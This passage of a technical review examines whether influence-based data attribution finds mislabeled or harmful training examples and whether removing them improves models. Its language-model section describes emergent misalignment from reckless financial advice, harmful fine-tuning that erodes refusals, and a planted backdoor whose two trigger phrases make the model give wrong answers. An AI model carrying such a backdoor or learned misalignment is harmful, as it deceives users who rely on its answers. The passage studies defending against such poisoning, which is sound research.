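Vitel and Chhabra tested the proxy on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They used four language models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels and fine-tuned each model. They then deleted the 30% of examples ranked least useful by influence score and fine-tuned again from the same starting point.

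Their detection score, the noise detection rate, is the share of all wrong labels that fall within the deleted 30%, which is recall at that depth. With 900 wrong labels and 1,350 deletions, precision is always two-thirds of recall, so both give the same ranking. Even a perfect detector would discard 450 correct examples.

Besides TracIn, Vitel and Chhabra used the cosine similarity between gradients and DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence formula. They calculated each score separately for every combination of training example, validation example and layer. These scores are usually averaged, but then positive and negative scores can cancel out, and a few very large ones can dominate.

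Their alternative is to use votes. For each validation example that the model classifies correctly, they give k votes to the training example ranked least useful for it, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. They then delete training examples in order of total votes, starting with the highest. This can make a large difference. For Mistral on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, deletion using scores from the final classification layer led to 74.1% accuracy with averaged TracIn scores and 90.3% with votes, compared with 80.8% after random deletion.

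The next table shows the rank correlation between the noise detection rate and accuracy after retraining, for three of the four models.

| Influence estimate | RoBERTa, average | RoBERTa, vote | Llama, average | Llama, vote | Mistral, average | Mistral, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| TracIn | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| TracIn, shared words only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
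| TracIn, ten strongest words | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cosine | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance of picking the better of two methods. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the method that finds more noise also gives the better model about 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.2, 64% at 0.4, 75% at 0.7, and 86% at 0.9.

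Differences between tasks could explain part of these correlations. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the influence methods were worst at separating wrong labels from right ones, and accuracy was low even without the injected noise. Pooling RTE with easier tasks will produce a positive correlation even when the choice of detector makes no difference within any task.

Vitel and Chhabra also tested an indicator from earlier work that measures how far the gradients of different training examples cancel out in each layer. Unlike the noise detection rate, it can be computed without knowing which labels are wrong. But its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, so it was much less useful than the noise detection rate.

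### When finding the noise did not help

On Llama, no method that used averaged scores beat random deletion overall, even when it removed a large share of the wrong labels. The next table compares the best of these methods, DataInf on the fifth to eighth attention layers, with random deletion and a noise-free reference. The reference removes all the wrong labels and enough random correct examples to bring the total deleted to 30%.

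| Task | Random deletion | DataInf | Noise-free reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 76.7% | 76.5% | 83.8% |
| MRPC | 71.6% | 70.9% | 79.9% |
| SST-2 | 89.5% | 88.1% | 93.5% |
| QQP | 80.2% | 77.5% | 84.4% |
| CoLA | 80.5% | 78.1% | 83.4% |
| MNLI | 73.3% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RTE | 56.3% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| STS-B | 82.2% | 78.9% | 85.9% |
| Mean | 76.3% | 75.8% | 82.2% |

The noise-free reference was about six points better than random deletion on average, so the wrong labels hurt performance and removing them could have helped. DataInf recovered most of the difference on RTE but did worse than random deletion on six of the other seven tasks.

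The simple model suggests how this can happen. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the wrong labels, which here means a precision of 40%. If all right labels were equally useful, deletion would leave an effective size of 1,875, compared with 1,134 after random deletion. But this advantage disappears if each falsely flagged example is worth about 1.7 times as much as an average right label. The noise detection rate would be 60% in either case. The wrong labels the detector found may also have been less harmful than the ones it missed.

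Vitel and Chhabra suspect that having relatively few layers made Llama's influence scores less reliable. The scores put many wrong labels at the useful end of the ranking. They then tried scores from the small part of the network that had found the most noise. With votes, three of these methods did better than random deletion on average, although the results varied a lot between tasks and seeds. Measuring influence where the most noise was found therefore seems to have helped a little.

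There was also a mismatch in the other direction on CoLA, the grammar task, where some of the RoBERTa models trained on filtered data that still contained wrong labels beat the noise-free reference. The reference discards correct examples at random, so an influence method could do better by discarding less useful ones. But chance could also explain occasional wins over the reference. With 500 test examples, an accuracy of about 83% has a standard error of 1.7 points, and Vitel and Chhabra report the best test accuracy reached during training, which tends to favour lucky runs.

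The paper compares deleting flagged data only with random deletion and the noise-free reference, so it doesn't show whether deleting flagged data beat training on all the data. In the simple model, a method that deletes 30% of the data at 20% noise needs a recall of about 51% to beat full-data training, compared with 30% to beat random deletion.

### Detection and usefulness as separate tasks

In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared 11 methods that assign a value to each training example. They mostly used logistic regression with 1,000 training examples. To detect wrong labels, they split the values into two clusters, flagged the lower one and calculated F1. In the point-removal test, they removed the most valuable examples first, so a good method should make accuracy fall quickly. In the point-addition test, they added the least valuable examples first, so a good method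 should keep accuracy low for as long as possible.

The table summarises their ratings, all relative to assigning values at random.

| Method | Wrong-label detection | Point removal | Point addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | Much better | No better | Much better |
| Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, KNN Shapley | Better | Much better | Much better |
| DVRL | Better | Better | Much better |
| AME | No better | Much better | Better |
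| Influence function, leave-one-out, LAVA, Data Banzhaf | No better | Better | Better |
| Volume-based Shapley | No better | No better | No better |

Detection scores and point-removal results often disagree. Data-OOB trains many models on random samples of the data, and values an example by how well the models that did not see it predict its label. It is not an attribution method, because it does not estimate the example's effect on a model. On one dataset with 20% noise, its detection F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random values. But removing its highest-valued examples often did less damage than removing random ones, probably because they were easy examples that the rest of the data could replace. AME, which estimates an example's average effect when added to random subsets of the data, showed the opposite pattern.

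Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding low-quality examples and finding the most helpful ones are different tasks. Deleting bad data mainly requires the first, so a poor point-removal result is not a strong reason to reject Data-OOB for that purpose.

Point addition agrees with detection much better. The five methods that beat random values at detection are also the five rated highest for point addition. However, point addition tests whether the lowest-valued examples make a bad training set on their own, which doesn't show that removing them from the full set would help. The Google Play apps flagged by prediction inconsistency made a terrible training set on their own, but deleting them still made the model worse. A direct test would remove the lowest-valued examples first and check whether accuracy rises.

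### When the proxy is usable

Detection scores are most useful for comparing methods on the same dataset, with the same errors and the same retraining procedure. They are less useful for predicting the gain across datasets, because it depends heavily on how much accuracy there is to recover. Fang and colleagues found nearly all the wrong labels on MNIST but gained almost nothing by deleting them. A method's score on injected errors may also be a poor predictor of how well it finds natural ones. On Natural Questions, self-influence ranked most shuffled answers fairly high but ranked most of the natural label errors in a small sample much lower.

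The methods should also delete the same number of examples. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning was less precise than the label-swap audit but led to a better model, apparently because it deleted many more wrong labels. Differences in the number of flags may also partly explain why the detection rankings in AQuA predicted the retrained models' performance so poorly.

The hardest condition to check is that the methods make similar kinds of false flag. Two methods can have the same precision even if one wrongly flags near-duplicates and the other wrongly flags the only examples of rare subtypes. The CIFAR-10 comparison may have worked so well partly because all nine attribution rankings came from related gradient calculations on the same network. Researchers who injected the noise know which flags are false. They can delete only those examples, retrain, and compare the accuracy with that of a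 model retrained after deleting the same number of random, correctly labeled examples. If deleting one method's false flags lowers accuracy much more than deleting another's, the first method's precision overstates how useful it is.

Even when all three conditions hold, the proxy only ranks methods. On CIFAR-10, GradSim aimed at the target logit was about twice as precise as random flagging, but deleting the points it flagged still made the model worse. Small differences in precision are also weak evidence of a difference in gain. TracIn and LiSSA, both aimed at the hard margin, differed by eight points in precision but produced almost the same gain. It makes sense to use detection scores to rule out weak methods, then retrain without the points flagged by each remaining method and compare the results with a model trained on the original data.

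## Removing flagged data to change a language model's behaviour

After a language model's main training, developers usually fine-tune it on a smaller set of prompts and responses. They often care less about test accuracy than about how the model behaves, such as how often it gives harmful advice. To reduce an unwanted behaviour, they can delete the fine-tuning examples that an attribution method scores highest for it, then fine-tune again. The flagged examples may have no mistake or wrong label to correct. For example, training on a kind and accurate reply to someone in distress might make the model more likely to say "your feelings are valid".

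### Precision without wrong labels

When experimenters mix harmful examples into a harmless dataset, the nearest equivalent of precision is the share of flagged examples that come from the harmful part. Rosser and Lee (*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, July 2026) mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on this mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which bad examples from one narrow area make a model misbehave in unrelated ones. For each flagging method, Rosser and Lee deleted the 6,000 examples it selected, retrained the model, and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions.

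| Examples deleted | Share from the harmful half | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| The harmful half exactly | 100% | 0.0% |

Activation similarity compares how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on a training example with how it shifts them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The probe is a logistic regression on activations, trained to separate responses that show the behaviour from those that don't. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each example against a written description.

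The influence function flagged slightly more of the harmful examples than activation similarity did, but the model retrained without the examples it flagged gave twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, sampling error is about one percentage point, although differences between training runs could add to it. Some harmful examples probably do much more damage than others.

Ordinary training data have no labels showing which examples are harmful. A reviewer can count how many flagged examples display the behaviour, but this count can include examples that don't cause it and miss others that do. The main evidence that a method works therefore comes from retraining the model without the flagged examples and comparing the result with a model retrained after random deletion.

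### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that measuring influence on the loss for one particular response favours training examples that share its wording or incidental topics. They replace the loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. A concept such as "evil" corresponds to a direction v in the activations a(x) of one layer, and its strength on a text x is f_v(x) = v · a(x). Putting this into the influence formula gives

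$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

where x is a response in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait, ∇f_v(x) is the gradient of the concept's strength with respect to the model's parameters, and g(z) and H are the training example's gradient and the Hessian, as before. A high score predicts that giving z more weight would strengthen the concept.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two faster scores by dropping the Hessian and simplifying the rest. The projection difference is the concept's strength in the training response minus its strength in the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter leaves out the subtraction, so it can give a high score to a response that the model would have produced anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary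 influence functions took 1,161, both excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

They tested these scores on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths problems with faulty reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for "evil" and sycophancy from 0 to 100. On Qwen, deleting the top-scored examples substantially lowered the evil score for all four datasets, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions each time.

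Training on only the top 10–20% had the opposite effect and could make the model much more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 to about 10. Some increase is expected because half of the full dataset was benign. A random sample of the misaligned half would be a better comparison because it would show whether the scores used to select the data also pick out the most damaging examples within that half.

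The scores that need less compute sometimes worked best. On the opinion and medical datasets, the projection difference reduced sycophancy in Qwen the most. But on the maths problems the vector filter sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong sum contains nothing recognisably evil. A gradient-based score is more likely to work there because it estimates what the model would learn from the example. Concept Influence also starts with a direction built for the same trait that the judge rates, which gives it an advantage over ordinary influence functions that has little to do with the formula.

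### Wrong answers, wrong explanations and a planted backdoor

The choice of target matters even when the data contain clear mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an explanation followed by an answer. They replaced the answer with a wrong one in 500 examples, and replaced the explanation with one from a different question in another 500. They ranked the examples with four attribution methods and measured average precision, which is about 0.10 for a random ranking.

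Scores aimed at the answer choice reached 0.64–0.94 for finding wrong answers, while those aimed at the loss on the explanation reached only 0.11–0.13. The order reversed for wrong explanations, where GradSim scored 0.60 when aimed at the explanation and 0.24 when aimed at the answer's margin over the next choice. A developer who tested detectors only on wrong answers could therefore choose one that misses most wrong explanations.

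In a second experiment, 500 of the 5,000 training examples planted a backdoor. If a question mentioned both a "Review Set" and an active "calibration protocol", the training answer was wrong. Another 500 examples mentioned the protocol with a "Practice Set" and kept the right answer, so the model had to learn the combination. After fine-tuning, the backdoor produced the planted answer 80.9% of the time. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, after Li, Zhao and colleagues deleted 500 examples and retrained the model.

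| Examples deleted | Share that were poisoned | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| GradSim, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, loss on whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| The poisoned examples exactly | 100% | 5.0% |

Accuracy on clean questions changed by less than one percentage point in every row. Deleting the examples that TracIn ranked highest removed the backdoor almost as well as oracle deletion, even though about 80 poisoned examples remained.

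Removing data with flags twice as precise as chance had almost no effect, while flags at 75% precision worked as well as perfect ones. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy rose fairly steadily with precision. In the middle rows of the backdoor results, outcomes varied widely between runs. For representation similarity, the standard deviation was 41 points, about what would result if the backdoor vanished in one run and survived intact in the other two.

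These results depend on already knowing the backdoor, because the test questions contained the trigger and the score targeted the planted answer. When the questions left out the trigger, or the score targeted the correct answer, no attribution method had an average precision above 0.31. The best method also varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked only 49% of the time, representation similarity reached 0.63 and TracIn 0.46.

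### Influence functions and cheaper filters

Much of the same team had earlier reached a more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones. Even with 230 benign examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama complied with rose from 0.24% to 90.5%. They then checked whether the training example ranked most influential for each harmful response was one of the 20.

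When half of the examples were harmful, three influence methods passed this test 92.5–95% of the time on Llama. When 8% were harmful, they passed 0.1–7.3% of the time, while a simple comparison of the model's internal representations passed 97.7% of the time. But the test looks only at the top example, which makes the simple method seem better than it would be for cleaning data. Its top 20 contained 51% of the harmful examples on Llama and 16% on Mistral, so deleting those 20 would have left most of the harmful data in Mistral's training set. The test did not involve retraining without the flagged examples.

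The paper gives three reasons for the failures:

- **The Hessian:** The usual numerical fix for a very large Hessian makes its inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The method then does little more than compare gradients.
- **Convergence:** It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores were unstable from one checkpoint to the next.
- **Parameters and behaviour:** Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters equally far (0.13 units), but only the harmful data made it unsafe.

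The third argument is the weakest. An influence function uses the direction of the parameter change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 units apart, so their parameters had moved in roughly perpendicular directions.

The choice of target may also explain some of the failures. The 2024 experiments used the loss. In the later backdoor experiment, TracIn's average precision was 0.48 with the loss on the whole response but 0.87 with the answer logit. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead computes gradients with respect to the model's activations, on the grounds that parameter gradients are too noisy and take too much computation.

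A language model acting as judge easily beat the influence function on the financial-advice data. But when Rosser and Lee scored examples for several behaviours, the judge needed more compute than the influence function, which does most of its computation once for all the behaviours. The probe needed much less compute than the judge and was nearly as effective. Attribution may still be useful when nobody can describe the problem in advance. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out that moderation classifiers cover only predefined categories, whereas attribution can start from a few examples of unsafe text.

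### Behaviours that unflagged data can produce

The behaviours in the experiments so far mostly came from a known, separate set of examples. Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven behaviours that arise in ordinary fine-tuning, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 7B model on about 25,000 examples, deleted the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, and retrained.

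Removing flagged data clearly changed only the model's refusal behaviour. For most of the other behaviours, no method did better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but deleting 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less often.

Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. They suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, because its intermediate training included similar data. Any examples of an assistant at work would then bring out the whole persona. When they started from a version without that training, deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Refusal seems to depend on particular examples,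 since adding the top 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data brought it back.

This suggests checking whether the behaviour also appears after training on data with no apparent connection to it. If it does, more precise flags are unlikely to help. However, the negative result may not carry over to full-scale training. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant-style answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3, and each behaviour's score came from just 100 questions.

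*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that deletion can fail even when influence scores identify examples that are useful for changing a model's behaviour. The study tested four models with one to seven billion parameters, using influence functions to find examples that affect abstention, the tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes moved the behaviour the wrong way. But replacing the responses in the selected examples with abstentions made the models abstain more, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

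The pattern was similar for safety. On a benchmark of harmful jailbreak prompts, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.79. Deleting the examples predicted to weaken refusal gave a score of 0.78. Rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for rewriting random examples. Testing the influence ranking only by deletion would not have shown this difference.

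### Deleting and flipping preference pairs

Developers also train models on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to a prompt and a label for the better one. The label is wrong if the annotator picked the worse response. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which predicts people's preferences, or to train the language model directly.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets, none of them an attribution method. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B directly on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model. This measures the final model's behaviour, which can improve or worsen without a matching change in how accurately a reward model predicts preferences on held-out pairs. The table shows the average reward for some of the methods. For the methods that use votes or a judge, the votes came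 from six public reward models and the judge was a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Judge, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
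| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Deleting pairs flagged by a majority vote was the only method that raised the reward on all four datasets. Overall, the 13 cleaning methods raised it in 22 of 52 cases. Deletion gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. This fits the simple two-class model, in which flipping needs more precise flags than deletion.

Some of the differences look more like chance. The unanimous-vote method deletes a subset of the pairs that the majority-vote method deletes, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the subset halved the reward and deleting the larger set raised it by a third. There was no random-deletion control. Using reward models both to clean the data and to score the results may also favour the voting methods, if the models tend to prefer the same responses.

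Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B learned from preference training to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Nobody had planted this behaviour in the data. Deleting the preference pairs that a probe flagged and then retraining the model significantly reduced the behaviour.

### Checking the rest of the model

A behaviour can become rarer because the model has become worse overall. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, deleting the examples flagged by a probe seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks. But the retrained model also resembled the original, partly trained model on all the other behaviours. Fine-tuning had largely failed, so the model did not behave like an assistant. If they had tested only the target behaviour, this would have looked like the probe's best result.

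Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. The rewriting that raised OLMo 2's safety score to 0.88 also lowered its score on XSTest, which checks for such refusals, from 0.52 to 0.25. Luo and colleagues found no comparable loss in their abstention experiments, where models kept their general abilities.

Kowal and colleagues measured both instruction following and evil behaviour after training on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of that improvement probably came from using less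 data. Most of the conversations were evidently unnecessary for this instruction-following test, so a large deletion did unusually little harm. Abilities that the test doesn't cover, such as knowledge of rare topics, may have depended on the other 95%.

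## An evaluation protocol for debugging value

A model can score higher after someone deletes flagged points even if the flags were useless. The experimenter might have used the test set to choose how many points to delete, or compared the new model with a baseline that had trained for too long. A sound protocol rules out such explanations one at a time.

### Three held-out sets

Some attribution methods score each training example by estimating how it affects predictions on held-out examples, which make up the attribution set. The evaluator uses a tuning set to choose how many training examples to delete and any other settings. The reported error comes from a test set that stays unused until all choices are final. Self-influence and training loss need only the training data, so evaluating those detectors doesn't require an attribution set.

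An experimenter who uses the same examples for attribution and tuning will tend to delete too much training data. Some training examples look harmful only because of which examples happen to be in the attribution set, and deleting them lowers the loss on that set without helping on other data. This overfitting can be severe when the set is small, such as the 100 validation examples Kong and colleagues used for relabelling.

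Reporting the error on the tuning set makes ordinary variation between training runs look like a gain. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and data order. Jordan then split the test set in half. By chance alone, the best quarter of runs on one half should beat the average on that half by about 0.27 percentage points, but on the other half those runs were only 0.02 points above average.

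Picking the best of several deletion sizes inflates the tuning score, just as picking the best of several seeds does. Suppose someone tries ten sizes that make no real difference, and the scores vary as much as Jordan's did. The best of the ten would look about 0.2 points better than average on 10,000 tuning examples, and about 0.7 points better on 1,000. Its expected advantage on an untouched test set would be zero.

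Near-duplicates across the training and test sets can also distort the result: if a test page is almost a copy of a training page, deleting the training page looks more harmful than it would on new data. Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, compared all 9,730 pairs of pages in a collection of Persian handwriting and found that 11.9% had texts more than 85% similar. They took their validation and test pages only from the 37 of 140 pages that had no significant overlap with any other.

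The cleaning procedure also has to leave the tuning and test sets unchanged. The small gain from flipping labels in the Google Play data disappeared once Dobles Montalvan and colleagues kept the validation apps and their labels fixed.

### Other ways to delete the same number of points

Deleting flagged points changes the training set's size and class balance as well as its noise rate. Five controls help separate these effects.

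| Control | What it deletes | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | The same number of points, chosen at random | The flags caused a change that any smaller training set would have brought |
| Class-matched deletion | Random points, with as many from each recorded class as the detector flagged | Removing errors caused a change that came from the new class balance |
| Deletion by training loss | The same number of points, starting with the highest loss | The gain required an attribution method |
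| Oracle deletion | Exactly the wrong labels | The detector failed, when there was nothing to gain |
| The same procedure on clean data | The points the detector flags when every label is right | The gain came from removing wrong labels |

An experiment on data selection shows why the random control matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek. They scored 62,562 training examples for reasoning quality and kept the best 15,607. Training on these gave a benchmark score of 69.5, the same as training on all the examples, while training on a random 15,607 gave 69.0. They had predicted that selecting by quality would beat random selection by more than two points. Without the random control, the 69.5 might have suggested that the quality score had found the quarter of the data that mattered.

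Class-matched deletion would have been a useful control for Brodley and Friedl's bushfire data, where the majority filter removed almost every day with a fire. Deleting the same number of fire days at random would probably have produced much of the same rise in accuracy.

Deletion by training loss is a fair baseline only if the loss is measured at a good point in training. Li and colleagues included random deletion, deletion by loss and clean data among their controls, but they took the loss from the final model, which had already fitted the wrong labels. Evaluators can use the tuning set to choose an earlier checkpoint.

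Oracle deletion usually removes a different number of points than the detector does. If a detector flags 500 points and the data contain 1,000 wrong labels, deleting 500 random mislabeled points shows what perfect precision would achieve with that many flags. The difference between this result and the detector's is due to which points the detector chose, and the difference between this result and full oracle deletion is due to how few it flagged.

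The clean-data control has two useful versions. If the number of flagged points is left to the detector, the control tests whether it avoids flagging good data. If the detector has to flag as many points as it did in the noisy data, the control measures how much accuracy drops when the model loses the kind of example the detector tends to flag by mistake. If removing flagged points from clean data raises accuracy, something other than wrong labels explains at least part of the gain.

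### The share of the available gain

The share of the available gain that a detector recovers is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{flagged}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

where each A is the test accuracy after deleting the flagged points, nothing, or exactly the wrong labels.

Suppose accuracy is 85.0% with no deletion, 84.8% after random deletion, 87.0% after deleting the flagged examples and 89.0% after oracle deletion. Deleting the flagged examples gains 2.0 percentage points, half of the 4.0 gained by oracle deletion. The detector's debugging value is 87.0 − 84.8 = 2.2 percentage points, of which 0.2 comes from avoiding the loss that random deletion causes.

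The two figures can support different decisions about whether to delete anything. A detector that reached 84.9% would have a debugging value of 0.1 points but a share of −2.5%, because leaving the data alone would have been better. The share can also exceed 100% if the detector finds harmful points with correct labels.

The share is unreliable when the available gain is small. If each accuracy in the example had an independent standard error of 0.2 points, the share of 50% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With an available gain of 0.4 points instead of 4.0, the standard error would be about 60 percentage points. When the gain is this small, it is better to report only the accuracies.

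### Errors in the test labels

Let a be the increase, after cleaning, in the number of correctly labelled test examples that a two-class model gets right, and let b be the same increase for mislabelled examples. When the model becomes right about a mislabelled example, its measured score falls because the new prediction contradicts the recorded label. The true gain is therefore a + b, while the measured gain is a − b.

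If a share t of the test labels are wrong, and the errors are independent of the changes in the model's predictions, then a true gain of D divides into a = (1 − t)D and b = tD. The measured gain is

$$(1-t)D - tD = (1-2t)D$$

With two classes and 10% of test labels wrong, an accuracy gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.6. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, generalize this to K classes, where uniform noise multiplies the gain by 1 − Kt/(K − 1) and t is the fraction of wrong test labels. With ten classes and the same 10% noise, the gain appears as about 1.8. Toner and Storkey tested the formula on a network trained on handwritten digits with 36% noise, and the network's accuracy on noisy labels closely followed the prediction at each stage of training.

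Shared errors can turn the measured gain into a loss, not just shrink it. Suppose a test set has 1,000 letters and memos, and 50 of the letters are mislabeled "memo", a mistake also common in the training data. Before cleaning, the model calls 40 of these letters memos. After cleaning, it calls only ten of them memos and does slightly better on the other 950 documents.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
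|---|---|---|
| Right about the 950 correctly labelled pages | 900 | 910 |
| Right about the 50 mislabelled letters | 10 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy against the recorded labels | 94.0% | 92.0% |

Here a is 10 and b is 30, so a true gain of four points looks like a loss of two. This reversal happens whenever b is larger than a.

Shared errors seem to be a practical problem in benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the examples in the development set of one benchmark, BIRD, contain errors. If the hidden test set were clean and independent, the rankings of the top 30 systems on the development and test sets should have a Kendall's τ of about 0.41. The actual figure was 0.66, which is consistent with the same kinds of error raising the same systems' scores on both sets. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL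 Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a sample of BIRD and found only a weak correlation between the old and new rankings.

Random errors are much less disruptive. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) corrupted up to about 15% of its labels at random, and few models changed rank. A wrong label counts against every model, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference between two models' scores.

Comparing two models' accuracy may only require correcting the test labels where their predictions differ. If both models make the same prediction for an example, its label cannot affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 600 of 10,000 test examples, correct labels for those 600 are enough to calculate the exact difference in accuracy on the test set. The reviewers who correct the labels should not know which model made which prediction.

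Reviewing only one model's mistakes would be unfair because the review can raise that model's score but never lower it. Guo found a similar problem when correcting ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Accepting the correct classes alongside the original labels raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points. Its accuracy rose by only 1.0 point when the original labels were no longer accepted unless correct, because 13% of the answers first marked right had matched wrong labels.

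The labels in the tuning set matter too. Toner and Storkey used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, and in 93% of their settings the model was about as accurate as with clean ones. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) also argues, on theoretical grounds, that noisy validation sets are reliable for choosing between models. But Toner and Storkey proved that this choice is guaranteed to be right for every set of models only when the noise is uniform. When 42% of labels had been changed to one particular other class, selecting a model with noisy labels led to a decision tree with accuracy 18% below the best available.

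Choosing a deletion size is probably riskier than choosing when to stop, because a tuning set that shares the training set's errors penalises a model that no longer repeats them. George and colleagues' noisy validation labels had this effect.

### Cleaning test data and training data separately

Al-azzawi and colleagues measured the two effects separately on handwriting in Arabic script. Their model reads an image of one line of text. Its character error rate is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace in its output to match the recorded transcription, as a percentage of the transcription's length. Their detector, which is not an attribution method, flags lines with an error rate above 25%. Human reviewers then removed lines with problems such as a wrong transcription, an upside-down image or text in another script.

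The table shows character error rates on the test set, averaged over three training runs. (A sixth dataset, the Persian one, had no detectable errors.)

| Dataset | Training lines removed | Nothing cleaned | Test set cleaned | Both cleaned | Change from cleaning test set | Change from cleaning training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KHATT (Arabic) | 0.9% | 8.46% | No errors found | 8.41% | None | −0.05 |
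| Muharaf (historical Arabic) | 6.4% | 10.11% | 8.47% | 8.26% | −1.64 | −0.21 |
| PHTI (Pashto) | 1.3% | 8.22% | 7.42% | 7.33% | −0.80 | −0.09 |
| NUST-UHWR (Urdu) | 0.03% | 6.70% | 6.42% | 6.45% | −0.28 | +0.03 |
| Ajami (Hausa and Fulfulde) | 8.5% | 10.59% | 9.42% | 8.78% | −1.17 | −0.64 |

Most of the improvement came from cleaning the test set. Cleaning both parts of Muharaf reduced the measured error rate by 1.85 points, but cleaning the training data contributed only 0.21 of that, so reporting only the total would overstate the benefit of cleaning the training data. On the Urdu data, the reviewers removed five of 1,061 test lines, and the measured error rate still fell by 0.28 points.

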